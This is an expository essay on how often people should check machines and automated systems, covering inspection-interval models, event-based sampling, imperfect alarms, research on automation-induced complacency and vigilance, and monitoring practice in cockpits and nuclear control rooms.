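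Suppose the machine has a 1 per cent chance of failing between one signal and the next, each signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and the operator's threshold for stopping the machine is a 20 per cent probability of failure. A single bad signal from a machine that was working a moment ago raises the probability of failure to only 4 per cent, because failures are much rarer than wrong signals. A second bad signal raises it to 17 per cent and a third to 46 per cent, so the operator stops the machine. If the third signal is good instead, the probability drops to 5 per cent.

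When the chance of failure is constant, checking once the probability that the machine has failed crosses a threshold finds faults at least as soon as any other rule with the same rate of false alarms. If the signals carry no information, this rule produces periodic checks, because the probability rises with time alone and crosses the threshold at regular intervals. If the signals are perfect, the operator stops the machine only when it has failed. Pollock and Alden set the threshold by comparing how each choice affects scrap and stoppages, since the costs are often hard to estimate. A high threshold isn't always better. In one of their examples, a lower one gave the same output of good parts with less scrap.

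*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares two ways of controlling a randomly drifting quantity. A controller can reset it to zero at fixed times, or only when it reaches a limit, a distance d from zero in either direction. If the variance grows by 1 per unit of time, resetting every h units gives an average variance of h/2. Resetting at the limit gives an average of d² units between resets and an average variance of d²/6. At the same average rate of resets, using the limit therefore gives a third of the variance. The advantage rises to 4.7 times over a conventional periodic controller, which holds its correction steady between samples instead of resetting the quantity at once. Later work, summarised in *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026), proved that acting on a limit is optimal for this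 type of drift under a constraint on the average sampling rate.

In the earlier example of steady drift with $8 checks, the best periodic schedule cost $4 an hour. A free sensor that alerted the supervisor only when the error reached about 1.9 units would cut the total to $2.31 an hour, with an alert about every 7 hours. A sensor is therefore worth having only if it costs less than the $1.69 an hour it saves. It can take readings at short intervals instead of monitoring continuously. By Åström and Bernhardsson's formula, taking 100 readings in the average period between resets adds about 5 per cent to the variance, while taking ten adds about 45 per cent.

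The factor of three applies to a single quantity. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2017) extends the comparison to n drifting quantities that the controller resets together, and proves that the factor then lies between 1 + 2/n and 3. If ten quantities drift independently and matter equally, periodic resets have only 1.2 times the variance of event-based resets, a difference that may not justify ten sensors.

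Acting at fixed times can work better than waiting for an event to trigger action. Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023), in *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, studied a group of machines that try to stay in agreement, each sending a message when its own value has drifted too far. Beyond a certain number of machines, fixed times work better, because each machine reacts only to its own drift, while the goal is to keep them all close together. Rabi and Johansson analysed limits when messages can get lost on a shared channel, and Meister and colleagues note that periodic control can work better there too once enough messages are lost. Under periodic control, another message is due soon after a lost one.

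### What an imperfect alarm leaves to the supervisor

If an alarm misses some faults, the supervisor can check less often but still has to check. If it catches 90 per cent of the faults in the main example, the ones it misses occur once every 2,000 hours, so the supervisor should check every 6.3 hours instead of every 2. If it catches only half, the interval is 2.8 hours.

False alarms require a different adjustment. Suppose the alarm tests the machine once a minute and gives a false alarm in one test out of 1,000. A real fault occurs about once in 12,000 minutes, so there are 12 false alarms for each real one. It is still worth responding to every alarm, because each response costs $1, while ignoring an alarm for an hour means a 1 in 13 chance of losing $100, an expected loss of nearly $8. Responding to the alarms costs about 7 cents an hour in total, compared with $1.00 an hour for the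 periodic checks they replace.

People respond to the two kinds of error only partly as the calculation recommends. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, leaving the system alone while the alarm is silent. In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley reported an experiment in which people did a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a system. An alarm that missed faults mainly reduced reliance, as the calculation recommends. One that gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more. This loss of reliance is harder to justify, because giving false alarms doesn't make an alarm more likely to miss a fault. The participants may have stopped trusting the alarm altogether, or they may have had too few trials to learn the two error rates separately.

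The alarm can also break down without telling anyone. Suppose that it catches every fault while it works, but fails silently once every 2,000 hours, and that a $1 check tests both the alarm and the machine. A loss now requires the alarm to fail first and the machine to fail after it, before the next check. The expected loss is about L × r × a × T²/6 per hour, where a is the alarm's failure rate, and the best interval is:

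T* = ∛(3c / (L × r × a))

This comes to about 23 hours. With a daily check and a good alarm, the cost is about 7 cents an hour, plus the cost of the alarm itself. If nobody ever tests the alarm, the machine will eventually fail while the alarm is broken, and the loss will continue at $100 an hour because everyone will assume from the silence that the machine is working.

### Harm that is over before the check

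Every formula so far depends on a loss that builds up while nobody is looking. Some failures do all their damage at once, as when a machine drops a load on someone or a bank sends an irrevocable payment to the wrong account. If each such failure does harm H, and nothing can detect it coming or undo it afterwards, then:

Total cost per hour = c/T + rH

The interval T affects only the cost of the checks. The expected harm is the same whether somebody checks every minute or once a year, so the calculated optimum is not to check at all.

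Many faults do both kinds of damage. If each failure in the main example also did $500 of immediate harm, the total cost would rise by $2.50 an hour; if it did $50,000, the total would rise by $250 an hour. The best interval would still be 2 hours in both cases. Checking every half hour instead would add over a dollar an hour to the cost without preventing any of the immediate harm.

There are exceptions. A fault that keeps causing separate accidents does have an hourly loss, because finding it after the first accident prevents the rest. A check may also reveal why the accident happened, and a design change may then lower r. Some disasters also give a warning. *Cost optimization of imperfect non-periodic inspections in a delay-time model* (Sung, 2012) considers defects that turn into failures only after a delay, during which an inspector can find them. *Cost effective scheduling of imperfect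 inspections in systems with hidden failures* (Levitin, Xing and Huang, 2019) distinguishes hidden failures, which leave the system running, from fatal ones, which destroy it, and allows for a rescue in between.

How often a system should be checked depends on how much warning it gives before it fails. If a crack always takes three hours to become a break, checks that never miss a crack will catch every one if made every three hours, half if made every six hours, and a tenth if made every 30 hours. If each check has only a 50 per cent chance of finding the crack, hourly checks allow three chances and still miss one crack in eight. Shorter warnings require more frequent checks, and periodic checks cannot catch a failure in advance if it gives no warning.

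If a failure can't be reversed, the check has to come before the action. Suppose one payment in 10,000 would cause an irreversible loss of $50,000, and a person who approves each payment would stop 80 per cent of the bad ones. Approval would save an average of $4 a payment, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that, including the cost of delaying good payments. The total cost of approval rises with the number of payments, not the number of hours, so a fast system can easily require more approvals than anyone can give properly.

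A physical limit can prevent the harm without anyone watching the system. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and an interlock keeps a press from closing while its guard is open. Limits also block some harmless acts, such as a safe run at a slightly higher pressure. They can also fail without any sign. A relief valve that has rusted shut does no harm until the pressure rises, so the engineer can work out how often to test it in the same way as for the standby generator.

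## When does infrequent checking count as complacency?

A supervisor should check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one, so checking rarely is not necessarily a mistake. Complacency means checking less often than is warranted. In 1976, analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects pilots' confidential accounts of incidents, defined it as self-satisfaction that makes people stop watching because they wrongly assume all is well. This definition describes a state of mind, but experimenters can record only what people look at and what they miss, and they disagree about whether such records show complacency.

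### Two faults in ten minutes

Most of the argument concerns an experiment that the psychologist Raja Parasuraman published with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993. They gave 24 people a computer task that imitates parts of a pilot's job. Each person steered with a joystick and kept fuel tanks at the right level while engine gauges sometimes went out of limits. An automatic system corrected most of these faults. When it didn't, the person was supposed to notice and press a key.

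The gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. The automation always corrected 14 of them (87.5 per cent) for one group and 9 (56.25 per cent) for another. For the remaining two groups, it switched between these levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked for four half-hour sessions.

People caught only about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they detected faults well whether or not the reliability changed. The poor performance therefore depended on having other work to do.

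The gauges had been at the edge of the screen, so people might have missed the faults because they were looking elsewhere. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre and got the same result, though from only 12 people. May and colleagues varied the automation's reliability and found that people caught more failures when it was less reliable, but fewer than when they did the whole job by hand. Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail just once in half an hour, and people were more likely to miss the failure if it came late.

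Larger studies have since distinguished automation's misses from its false alarms. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. The participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse when the workload was high. A false alarm draws attention to itself, but a miss produces no alert, so the person finds it only by checking.

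The participants also spread their looks about equally over the three displays. If each display handles the same number of events and faults do damage until somebody finds them, then under the square-root rule the displays should get 47, 33 and 19 per cent of the looks, with the least reliable getting the most. By that standard, people checked the best display too often and the worst one too seldom, but equal shares lead to only about 12 per cent more damage than the best division.

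Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) describes a study in which 40 students did the same three kinds of task and filled in a questionnaire meant to measure this tendency. Those with high scores were worse at monitoring the automated system, but they were also worse at tracking, which they did by hand. Someone who neglects the automated system because they trust it should have more attention left for tracking. The scores also correlated with scores on questionnaires about everyday lapses of attention (0.71) and proneness to boredom (0.60), so the complacency questionnaire may largely measure how easily a person's attention wanders.

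### What a missed fault proves

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that nobody had yet demonstrated complacency. A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking at the fuel tanks when a gauge fault comes and goes. A missed fault shows that the person wasn't looking at the gauge at that moment, perhaps for good reason.

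Suppose that a gauge fault shows for ten seconds and then clears, and that a look always reveals a fault that is showing. A person who looks every ten seconds catches every fault, and one who looks every 30 seconds catches a third of them, about the same share as the groups with constant reliability caught. With the more reliable automation, two uncorrected faults occur in 600 seconds and each shows for ten, so any one look has a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. If missing a fault is as bad as the disruption from 20 looks, the average benefit of a look is only two-thirds of the disruption it causes, so the best policy is never to look at the gauges. A person who followed this policy would miss every fault, and an experimenter who counted only detections would call that person extremely complacent.

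The less reliable automation leaves seven faults uncorrected in ten minutes, which raises the chance that a look finds one to about 1 in 9. The benefit of looking is then more than twice the drawback, so the person should look every ten seconds.

Moray and Inagaki concluded that calling someone complacent requires a record of how often they looked and a calculation of how often they should have. Moray called monitoring at the right rate "eutactic", from Greek words for good order. Someone who checks less often than that is complacent, and someone who checks more often is sceptical. The subjects who bought too many updates in Sheridan and Rouse's experiment were sceptics by this definition, although their prediction errors alone would not suggest it.

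The 1993 experiment could not meet this requirement, because it measured detections and not eye movements. It also had no clear optimum to compare participants against. To calculate one, an experimenter has to specify how many points of tracking error a missed gauge fault is worth, and the participants have to know this too. Moray had earlier quoted a warning by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen that payoffs in laboratory tasks are artificial and low, while mistakes in real tasks can have extremely serious consequences. A student who gives little attention to a gauge in the laboratory, where nothing depends on it, may watch a real engine much more closely.

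However, the objection shows only that the participants' detection rates are compatible with both good monitoring and neglect, not that the participants were monitoring well.

### A model in which reliability drops out

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to supply the missing optimum for monitoring in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. They could then use published results to compare each person's monitoring with the strategy that had the lowest penalty.

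The people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but their efficiency improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with blaming complacency for the group's poor performance. Complacency should grow as people get used to automation that works, whereas people learning a task get better at it.

This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A person can have high costs from checking too seldom or from making too many badly timed checks, and only the first is complacency. People may also improve over two hours and still check too seldom at the end.

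In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was. This result is harder to reconcile with the failure-rate formula in the last section, which calls for longer intervals between checks when faults are rarer. Reliability may not affect a sampling calculation for several reasons, described next, though their model may not use any of them.

Senders's rule does not include the automation's reliability, since the number of looks a gauge needs depends on how fast the pointer moves, not on how often the automation fails to correct it. Reliability also makes no difference if the person must catch every fault with as few looks as possible. If faults show for ten seconds, the person must look every ten seconds, whether there is one fault a minute or one a year.

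It can drop out even when the calculation weighs the costs. Let f be the number of uncorrected faults per second, w the time each one shows, M the cost of missing one and c the cost of a look. If the looks are evenly spaced and T is at least w, each fault has a chance w/T of being seen, so:

Total cost per second = c/T + fM(1 − w/T) = fM + (c − fMw)/T

The best interval depends on the sign of c − fMw. If an average look saves more than it costs, the total falls as T gets shorter, and the best interval is w, because looking more often finds nothing extra. If a look saves less than it costs, the best interval is infinite. Reliability therefore determines whether a person should look at all, but if they should, it doesn't affect how often.

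This depends on the looks being evenly spaced, which is difficult with a joystick in one hand and fuel pumps to manage. If the looks come at random times, with an average interval of T, the chance of missing a fault is exp(−w/T) and the best average interval is:

T* = w / ln(fMw/c)

This holds when fMw is greater than c, since otherwise the person should not look. With a missed fault as costly as 50 looks, the results for the two levels of automation in the 1993 experiment would be:

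| | Automation corrects 14 faults in 16 | Automation corrects 9 faults in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval, evenly spaced looks | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Faults caught | 100% | 100% |
| Best average interval, random looks | 20 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Faults caught | 40% | 83% |

So the same costs can make reliability irrelevant or very important, depending on whether the person can check at regular intervals. A supervisor who checks at random times and catches 40 per cent of the faults left by the better automation is eutactic, meaning that they check at the optimal rate.

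Outside the laboratory, most faults also don't clear by themselves after a few seconds. Moray defined failure detection as noticing a permanent change, one that keeps a system out of its normal range long enough that somebody has to step in. The failure-rate formula applies to such faults, and under it, 3.5 times as many failures means checking 1.9 times as often. Reliability therefore matters for most of the systems that people are employed to supervise, whether or not it matters for a gauge that flickers.

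None of these models explains the main result of 1993. The groups whose automation kept changing had an average of 4.5 uncorrected faults every ten minutes, between the 2 and the 7 of the groups with constant reliability. If people had matched their checking to the average failure rate, the changing groups would have come out in the middle. Instead they did much better than the constant groups, and a high or low starting level made no significant difference. (Each group had only six people, so a moderate difference could easily have escaped notice.)

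There may be a good reason to check automation more often when its reliability varies. A check can reveal a fault and also show whether the automation has entered a bad period, which helps the person decide when to check next. When reliability has been steady for an hour, the person learns very little from a check about the next ten minutes. But this could justify only a modest amount of extra checking, and it doesn't explain why people left with seven faults every ten minutes missed so many of them. They probably missed some because they checked too little or paid poor attention when they did check.

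### Trust

People might check too seldom because they trust the automation more than it deserves. In a study published in 1996, Bonnie Muir and Moray had operators run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with a pump that could be controlled automatically or by hand. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even an error that had no effect on the plant's output. The more the operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same pump, but not to a separate component.

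A eutactic supervisor would show the same inverse relationship, because if trust is a person's estimate of reliability, more trust should lead to fewer checks. Complacency begins when trust exceeds what the evidence supports. With the costs in the last section's main example, a supervisor who believes the machine fails once in 2,000 hours, when it really fails once in 200, will check every 6.3 hours instead of every 2. That interval would be optimal if the belief were correct, but it raises the actual cost from $1.00 an hour to $1.74.

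Gouraud (2017) defines complacency as blind reliance that leads operators to overestimate a system's competence and so put less effort into monitoring it. An experimenter could test for this by asking people how often they expect the automation to fail and calculating the best interval between checks from their answers. Accurate failure statistics should solve the problem if people check at that interval, but won't help much if they check less often than their own beliefs justify.

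Predicting what people will do from a rating of trust alone is risky. In 2007 Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people who trusted an automated system more monitored it less effectively. But in a study by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL), neither people's general tendency to trust automation nor their trust at the time predicted how much they used it. The kind of task and the workload mattered more. People were more likely to hand over changeable tasks such as tracking, and a heavier workload made them more likely to comply with the automation. Using automation also improved their scores, so heavy reliance was sensible for many of them. However, the laboratory measured how much people used the automation, not how often they checked it, and a person can hand over a task and still check it every minute.

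### Checking a diagnosis

A standard is easier to set when an automated aid gives advice, because an experimenter can list the facts needed to verify it. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey did this in 2008 with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could call up the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis, and the computer recorded which ones they opened. The researchers measured complacency as the share of necessary readings that participants did not open.

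Participants often acted without opening all the necessary readings. Those who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training checked more than those who had only heard that it could be wrong, but even they did not check everything. Near the end the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the minority of participants who followed it had generally checked less than the others.

This comes closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for, since it records the checking itself and compares it with a standard set in advance. But full verification is a demanding standard, and it ignores how long checking takes and how much harm an error does. Suppose verifying a diagnosis takes one minute and a wrong repair wastes 30 minutes. If the aid is wrong one time in ten, verifying saves three minutes on average, so everyone should do it. If the aid is wrong one time in a hundred, verifying takes 60 seconds and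 saves an average of 18. A person who skips it is then complacent by the experiment's measure but eutactic by Moray's. In a real spacecraft, where a wrong repair might kill the crew, that person would probably be complacent by both measures.

In later experiments with the same system, Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch found that some participants who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it, including those that contradicted it. These participants had either not taken in what they saw or had explained it away.

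A supervisor who expects the automated aid to be right may appear to check at exactly the right rate and still miss many faults. Neither a count of mouse clicks nor an eye tracker can detect this bias. More frequent checks are unlikely to compensate, since someone who reads a pressure gauge expecting the aid to be right will probably read it the same way five minutes later. It would help more to have supervisors form their own diagnosis before they see the aid's, or to have a colleague who doesn't know what the aid recommended take a look.

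### Long watches

People also get worse at detecting rare signals as a watch goes on, even when they have nothing else to do. Norman Mackworth showed this in 1948, after wartime concern about radar operators who missed submarines. His subjects watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, and pressed a key on the rare occasions when it took a double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

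The vigilance decrement differs from complacency, at least as Moray defined it, because Mackworth's subjects had no other display to look at and no automation to trust. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, treat the two as separate contributors to the trouble operators have when automation goes wrong and they have lost track of what it is doing.

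Detections can fall for two reasons. The observer may become less able to distinguish a double step from a single one, which is a loss of sensitivity, or may see as well as before but want stronger evidence before pressing the key. The false alarm rate distinguishes the two cases. Suppose an observer at first catches 84 per cent of the signals and responds wrongly to 16 per cent of the non-signals, and later catches only 69 per cent of the signals. On the standard model, with bell-shaped noise, false alarms would drop to about 7 per cent if the observer had only become more cautious. If they stayed at 16 per cent, sensitivity must have fallen.

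In 1979 Parasuraman reported that sensitivity declines mainly when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with something held in memory. In other tasks, people mostly become more reluctant to report a signal. This can be rational, because someone who expects many signals and finds few should demand more evidence before reporting one, as long as false alarms do some harm. Part of the decline in detections may therefore come from observers learning how rare signals are.

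Researchers still don't agree on what explains the rest. The most popular account is that watching uses up a limited mental resource, but *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls this account vague and at best qualitative.

For a supervisor who makes separate checks, the decrement matters if it lowers the chance that a check finds a fault. If that chance fell from 85 to 72 per cent over a shift, roughly as in Mackworth's experiment, the formula for imperfect checks would shorten the best interval between checks by about 13 per cent. The supervisor would then have to check more often while already checking less well. A fresh observer is usually better, and Mackworth found that alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests largely prevented the decline. His subjects watched continuously, so a person who looks up from other work for a few seconds every ten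 minutes might show a much smaller decline.

### The reply to Moray and Inagaki

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, accepted that complacency means monitoring less often than some standard, and added that it must visibly affect performance. But they attributed it more to attention than to attitude. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people shift attention to the tasks that will go wrong without them. This explains why the same automation caused no trouble in the second 1993 experiment, once the tracking and fuel tasks were removed. It also explains why moving the gauges to the centre didn't help, since people can look at a display while attending to something else.

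Eye movements give this account some support. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman reported a study of experienced air traffic controllers whose automated aid failed to point out a conflict between aircraft. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

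That result is hard to reconcile with Bagheri and Jamieson's finding that people monitored more efficiently over time. The two results may concern different measures, since a person can learn to make fewer useless checks and still miss the same faults.

The reply is weakest here, because moving attention to the manual tasks may also be the right thing to do. Experimenters often judge fault detection against how well people do when they control everything by hand. In the 1993 task, a person with no automation has 16 faults to deal with every ten minutes, and one with the better automation has 2. If the faults persisted until someone found them, a eutactic (optimally sampling) supervisor with the automation would look only about a third as often as one without it, and would find each fault later. The automation is partly meant to let people check less, so worse detection than under manual control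 is expected. As Moray and Inagaki said, the standard has to be based on the costs, which few of the experiments specify.

On the evidence so far, I would not call most of the missed faults proof of complacency. Even if nobody determines the optimal checking rate, the attention account has a practical advantage: it predicts that monitoring will be worst when the supervisor has urgent manual work and the automation has been steady for a while.

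### Aids that direct attention, and better AI

Automation that highlights where to look can change what people check without making them check less. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) combined two aids for simulated air traffic control, one that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced one. People benefited from having both when the advanced aid failed but the highlighting still worked. When the highlighting failed too, they were worse at noticing the advanced aid's failure, which suggests they had relied on the highlighting to find possible conflicts. Judged only by how often they looked, they might have seemed to be monitoring well.

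In a 2022 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard, measured how much effort professional recruiters put into judging AI advice. The recruiters assessed job applications with the help of an algorithm, and some had a better algorithm than others. Those with the better one spent less time on each application, relied on its recommendations more, and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one. This is stronger evidence of complacency than a missed gauge fault, because the extra reliance more than cancelled the benefit of the better advice. The recruiters may still have saved enough time to make the lower accuracy worthwhile for themselves.

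A cost model has to specify whose costs it counts. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that motivating people to stay vigilant gets more expensive as AI makes fewer errors. For example, suppose that a careful check costs a reviewer $1 of effort and always catches an error, and that the employer can see only whether the final result is right. If the AI is wrong once in ten times, checking raises the chance of a right result from 90 to 100 per cent, so the employer must pay at least $10 for each right result to make checking worth the reviewer's effort. If the AI is wrong once in a hundred times, the bonus has to be at least $100. A reviewer who is offered less and stops checking is eutactic when judged by their own costs, but may be complacent when judged by the employer's. The employer would spend much less by paying for each error the reviewer catches. The bonus would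 still have to be $100, but the employer would pay it for only one result in a hundred, an average of $1 a result.

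## How is checking done in cockpits, control rooms and cars?

Airline pilots and nuclear plant operators largely decide for themselves how often to check the automation. Drivers using assisted steering have less freedom, because some cars track their eyes and warn them when they look away from the road for too long. Studies of pilots and plant operators have focused more on what people look at and what they take in than on how often they look.

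### What pilots look at

An airliner's automation can fly in many modes, each with its own rules for controlling height, speed or direction. In one mode it might climb to an altitude the pilot has set, while in another it follows the altitudes in the flight plan stored in the computer. A pilot who is wrong about the mode may not know what the aircraft will do next, even if they know its exact speed and altitude.

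The main flight display shows the current modes, but pilots select them on a separate panel, so they can easily look at the button and not at the display that shows whether the selection worked. Some modes also change without any action by the pilot. On Boeing's displays, a green box appears briefly around a new mode to attract attention, but pilots still miss 30 to 40 per cent of these highlighted changes, according to Boeing research quoted by the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation (2008).

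Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used an eye tracker to study how pilots monitor the automation. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each spent an hour flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. As Mumaw (2000) describes in *What's it doing now?*, the runway and cruising altitude changed during the flight, and air traffic control turned the aircraft off its planned route, so the pilot had to get the automation back into the right mode. The experimenters also put a false mode on the display three times to see whether the pilot would notice.

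The team reported in 2007 that the pilots watched basic flight readings much more than the indicators showing how they had set up the automation. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. At other times they looked at the new mode but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft. The team attributed these problems partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes and partly to displays that made the automation's state hard to see.

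Looking at the airspeed more often than at the mode makes sense because the airspeed changes all the time, but pilots know when many of the mode changes will happen. Suppose the mode changes 20 times in an hour, and 15 of those changes follow the pilot's own button presses. The pilot could verify all 15 by looking once after each press. To find each of the other five within ten seconds, the pilot would have to look every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour. A pilot therefore has much less excuse for failing to verify their own selection than for missing an automatic change. A pilot who understands the automation well can also predict some automatic changes, such as the one when the aircraft reaches its selected altitude, and look then.

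Looking more often would not help a pilot who sees the new mode but misunderstands it. Such misunderstandings also make eye-tracking records harder to interpret. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 747 study as evidence that looking at an indication does not ensure that a person is aware of it, and adds that people can be aware of information they have not looked at directly.

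In the simulator, an experimenter played the second pilot, so the study shows what one pilot missed rather than what a normal crew would miss. A second pilot helps less if both look at the same things at the same time. Suppose each pilot looks at an instrument for one second in every three. If they take turns, someone is looking at it 67 per cent of the time. This falls to 56 per cent if they look at random times, and to 33 per cent if they always look together. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and suggested that such parallel monitoring may account for some of what accident investigators call inadequate monitoring.

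### Checking by how little time is left

In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, lost 50 knots of airspeed in 22 seconds. Neither pilot noticed in time, the aircraft stalled, and all 49 people aboard and one on the ground died. At that rate, a pilot who checked the airspeed every ten seconds could have found it 23 knots lower than at the previous check. To be sure of noticing the loss before it exceeded 10 knots, the pilot would have had to check at least every 4.4 seconds.

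This crash was one of the accidents that led airlines, pilots' unions, manufacturers and US government agencies to set up a working group on monitoring. The group's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2014) advises pilots to vary their "sampling rate" with the aircraft's vulnerability. The aircraft is more vulnerable in phases of flight where it is more likely to leave its intended path, or where the consequences of leaving it would be worse.

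| Vulnerability | Examples | How often to look | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Level cruise above 10,000 feet | As often as when flying straight and level by hand | Allowed, but not for both pilots at once |
| Medium | Most of a climb or descent | As often as when approaching a turn or descent by hand | Short, essential tasks, usually for the pilot who is not flying |
| High | Final approach; the last 1,000 feet before levelling off | As often as when making a large change of path or speed by hand | None, unless it is essential and can't wait |

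The working group found no figures for how many seconds pilots should wait between looks. Its rule of thumb is that pilots should look often enough to notice a deviation before it becomes unmanageable.

Greater likelihood and severity also shorten the best interval in Carbonell's model and in the formula for hidden failures, but the guide's rule adds a deadline. Suppose an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute fails to level off, and going 300 feet too high would be dangerous. It covers those 300 feet in nine seconds. If the pilot needs four seconds to correct the climb, they have to look at least every five seconds. An aircraft that drifts off its cruising altitude at 100 feet a minute takes three minutes to cover the same distance, so the pilot could wait almost that long between looks.

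These deadlines, like those for catching gauge faults before they clear, don't depend on how much effort a look takes or how reliable the autopilot is. The guide's rates don't depend on reliability either, since they match how often a pilot looks when flying by hand. This is reasonable close to the ground, where a missed deviation can kill everyone aboard and the intense watching lasts only a few minutes. It is harder to justify for hours of level cruise, when a reliable autopilot is flying and there is usually plenty of time to correct a mistake. The working group itself compared monitoring in cruise to watching paint dry, and people are known to be bad at that kind of monitoring.

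The guide indirectly addresses what pilots give up by looking, much of which is time for other work. The working group advises crews to move that work to quieter periods, for example by discussing the approach before they begin the descent. NASA researchers had reviewed 107 incident reports in which crews neglected one task while busy with another, and in 69 per cent of them the neglected task was monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot. A pilot who has to look down should also say so, because the other pilot then needs to look more often.

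The US National Transportation Safety Board found that inadequate monitoring, or failure to challenge the other pilot, played a role in 84 per cent of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over 12 years. This figure covers only flights on which nobody corrected the error in time, so it can't show how often pilots miss errors on flights that end safely. A better comparison comes from observers on ordinary flights, who found that crews they rated poor or marginal at monitoring mismanaged three times as many errors as crews they rated good or outstanding. But an observer who had just seen a crew mishandle an error may have rated its monitoring lower as a result.

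Pilots seldom find out that they are checking the autopilot too rarely, because the aircraft nearly always levels off even when nobody is watching. The Flight Safety Foundation lists this lack of feedback among the barriers to good monitoring. A pilot who loses concentration while landing by hand finds out immediately, but one who stops checking the autopilot may go years without any sign that the habit is dangerous.

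### Operators who rearrange the control room

Before the 747 study, Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns did a field study of how nuclear operators monitor a plant when nothing is wrong. They watched and interviewed operators at two Canadian plants, one with old analogue instruments and one with slightly more computer displays. In a typical Canadian control room, operators run several reactors from one large open space, and each reactor's operator can see the panels and alarms of the others.

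Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, described monitoring in normal operation as a form of problem-solving, whereas many people had assumed it was mainly a test of vigilance, in which the operator waits for something to happen. Operators chose what to look at based on what they knew about the state of the plant. They also changed the control room to suit the current situation, which the researchers called "finishing the design". Operators did this at both plants, although the equipment differed.

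MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture notes that draws on the study, lists some of the operators' methods. Operators cleared or disabled alarms that gave no useful information. They changed the set points of other alarms, the values at which they sound, to get earlier warnings. They also compared their readings with those of other reactors, and left doors open or put up sticky notes as reminders.

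Suppose the water level in a tank should stay at 60 per cent and the built-in alarm sounds at 20 per cent. If the level starts to fall by 1 percentage point a minute, the alarm sounds after 40 minutes. An operator who expects trouble can move the alarm to 55 per cent and get a warning after five minutes, without watching the gauge. This works like the limit that Åström and Bernhardsson analysed, in which the process triggers the next check. It also creates a new risk, because the next shift may not know where the alarm is set or which alarms are off.

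A fixed-interval model can't describe this behaviour, because it assumes that the supervisor has already decided what to look at and that a look becomes more valuable only as time passes. In a control room, one reading can suddenly make another worth taking. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs $10,000 and an ignored leak costs $40,000. When readings are normal, the chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000, so ignoring it costs $4 on average. Checking a second gauge that would show for certain whether there was a leak is then worth at most $4. Now suppose the first gauge shows a low level, and a leak and a faulty gauge are equally likely. Without more information, the operator should shut down, at an average cost of $5,000, because half of such shutdowns would be unnecessary. Checking the second gauge would avoid that cost, so it is now worth $5,000, even if the operator last looked a minute ago.

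Sheridan's method can produce this result if the supervisor recalculates the value of each possible look after every reading. The rates can also depend on what the supervisor knows. For example, if a pump normally fails once in 200 hours but once in 20 hours just after maintenance, the hidden-failure formula shortens the best interval between checks from 2 hours to 0.6 hours after maintenance, using the same costs as earlier. A model with changing expectations therefore accounts for much of what the operators did. But it still needs a list of what might be wrong and what each gauge would show in each case, and making that list is a large part of the operator's job.

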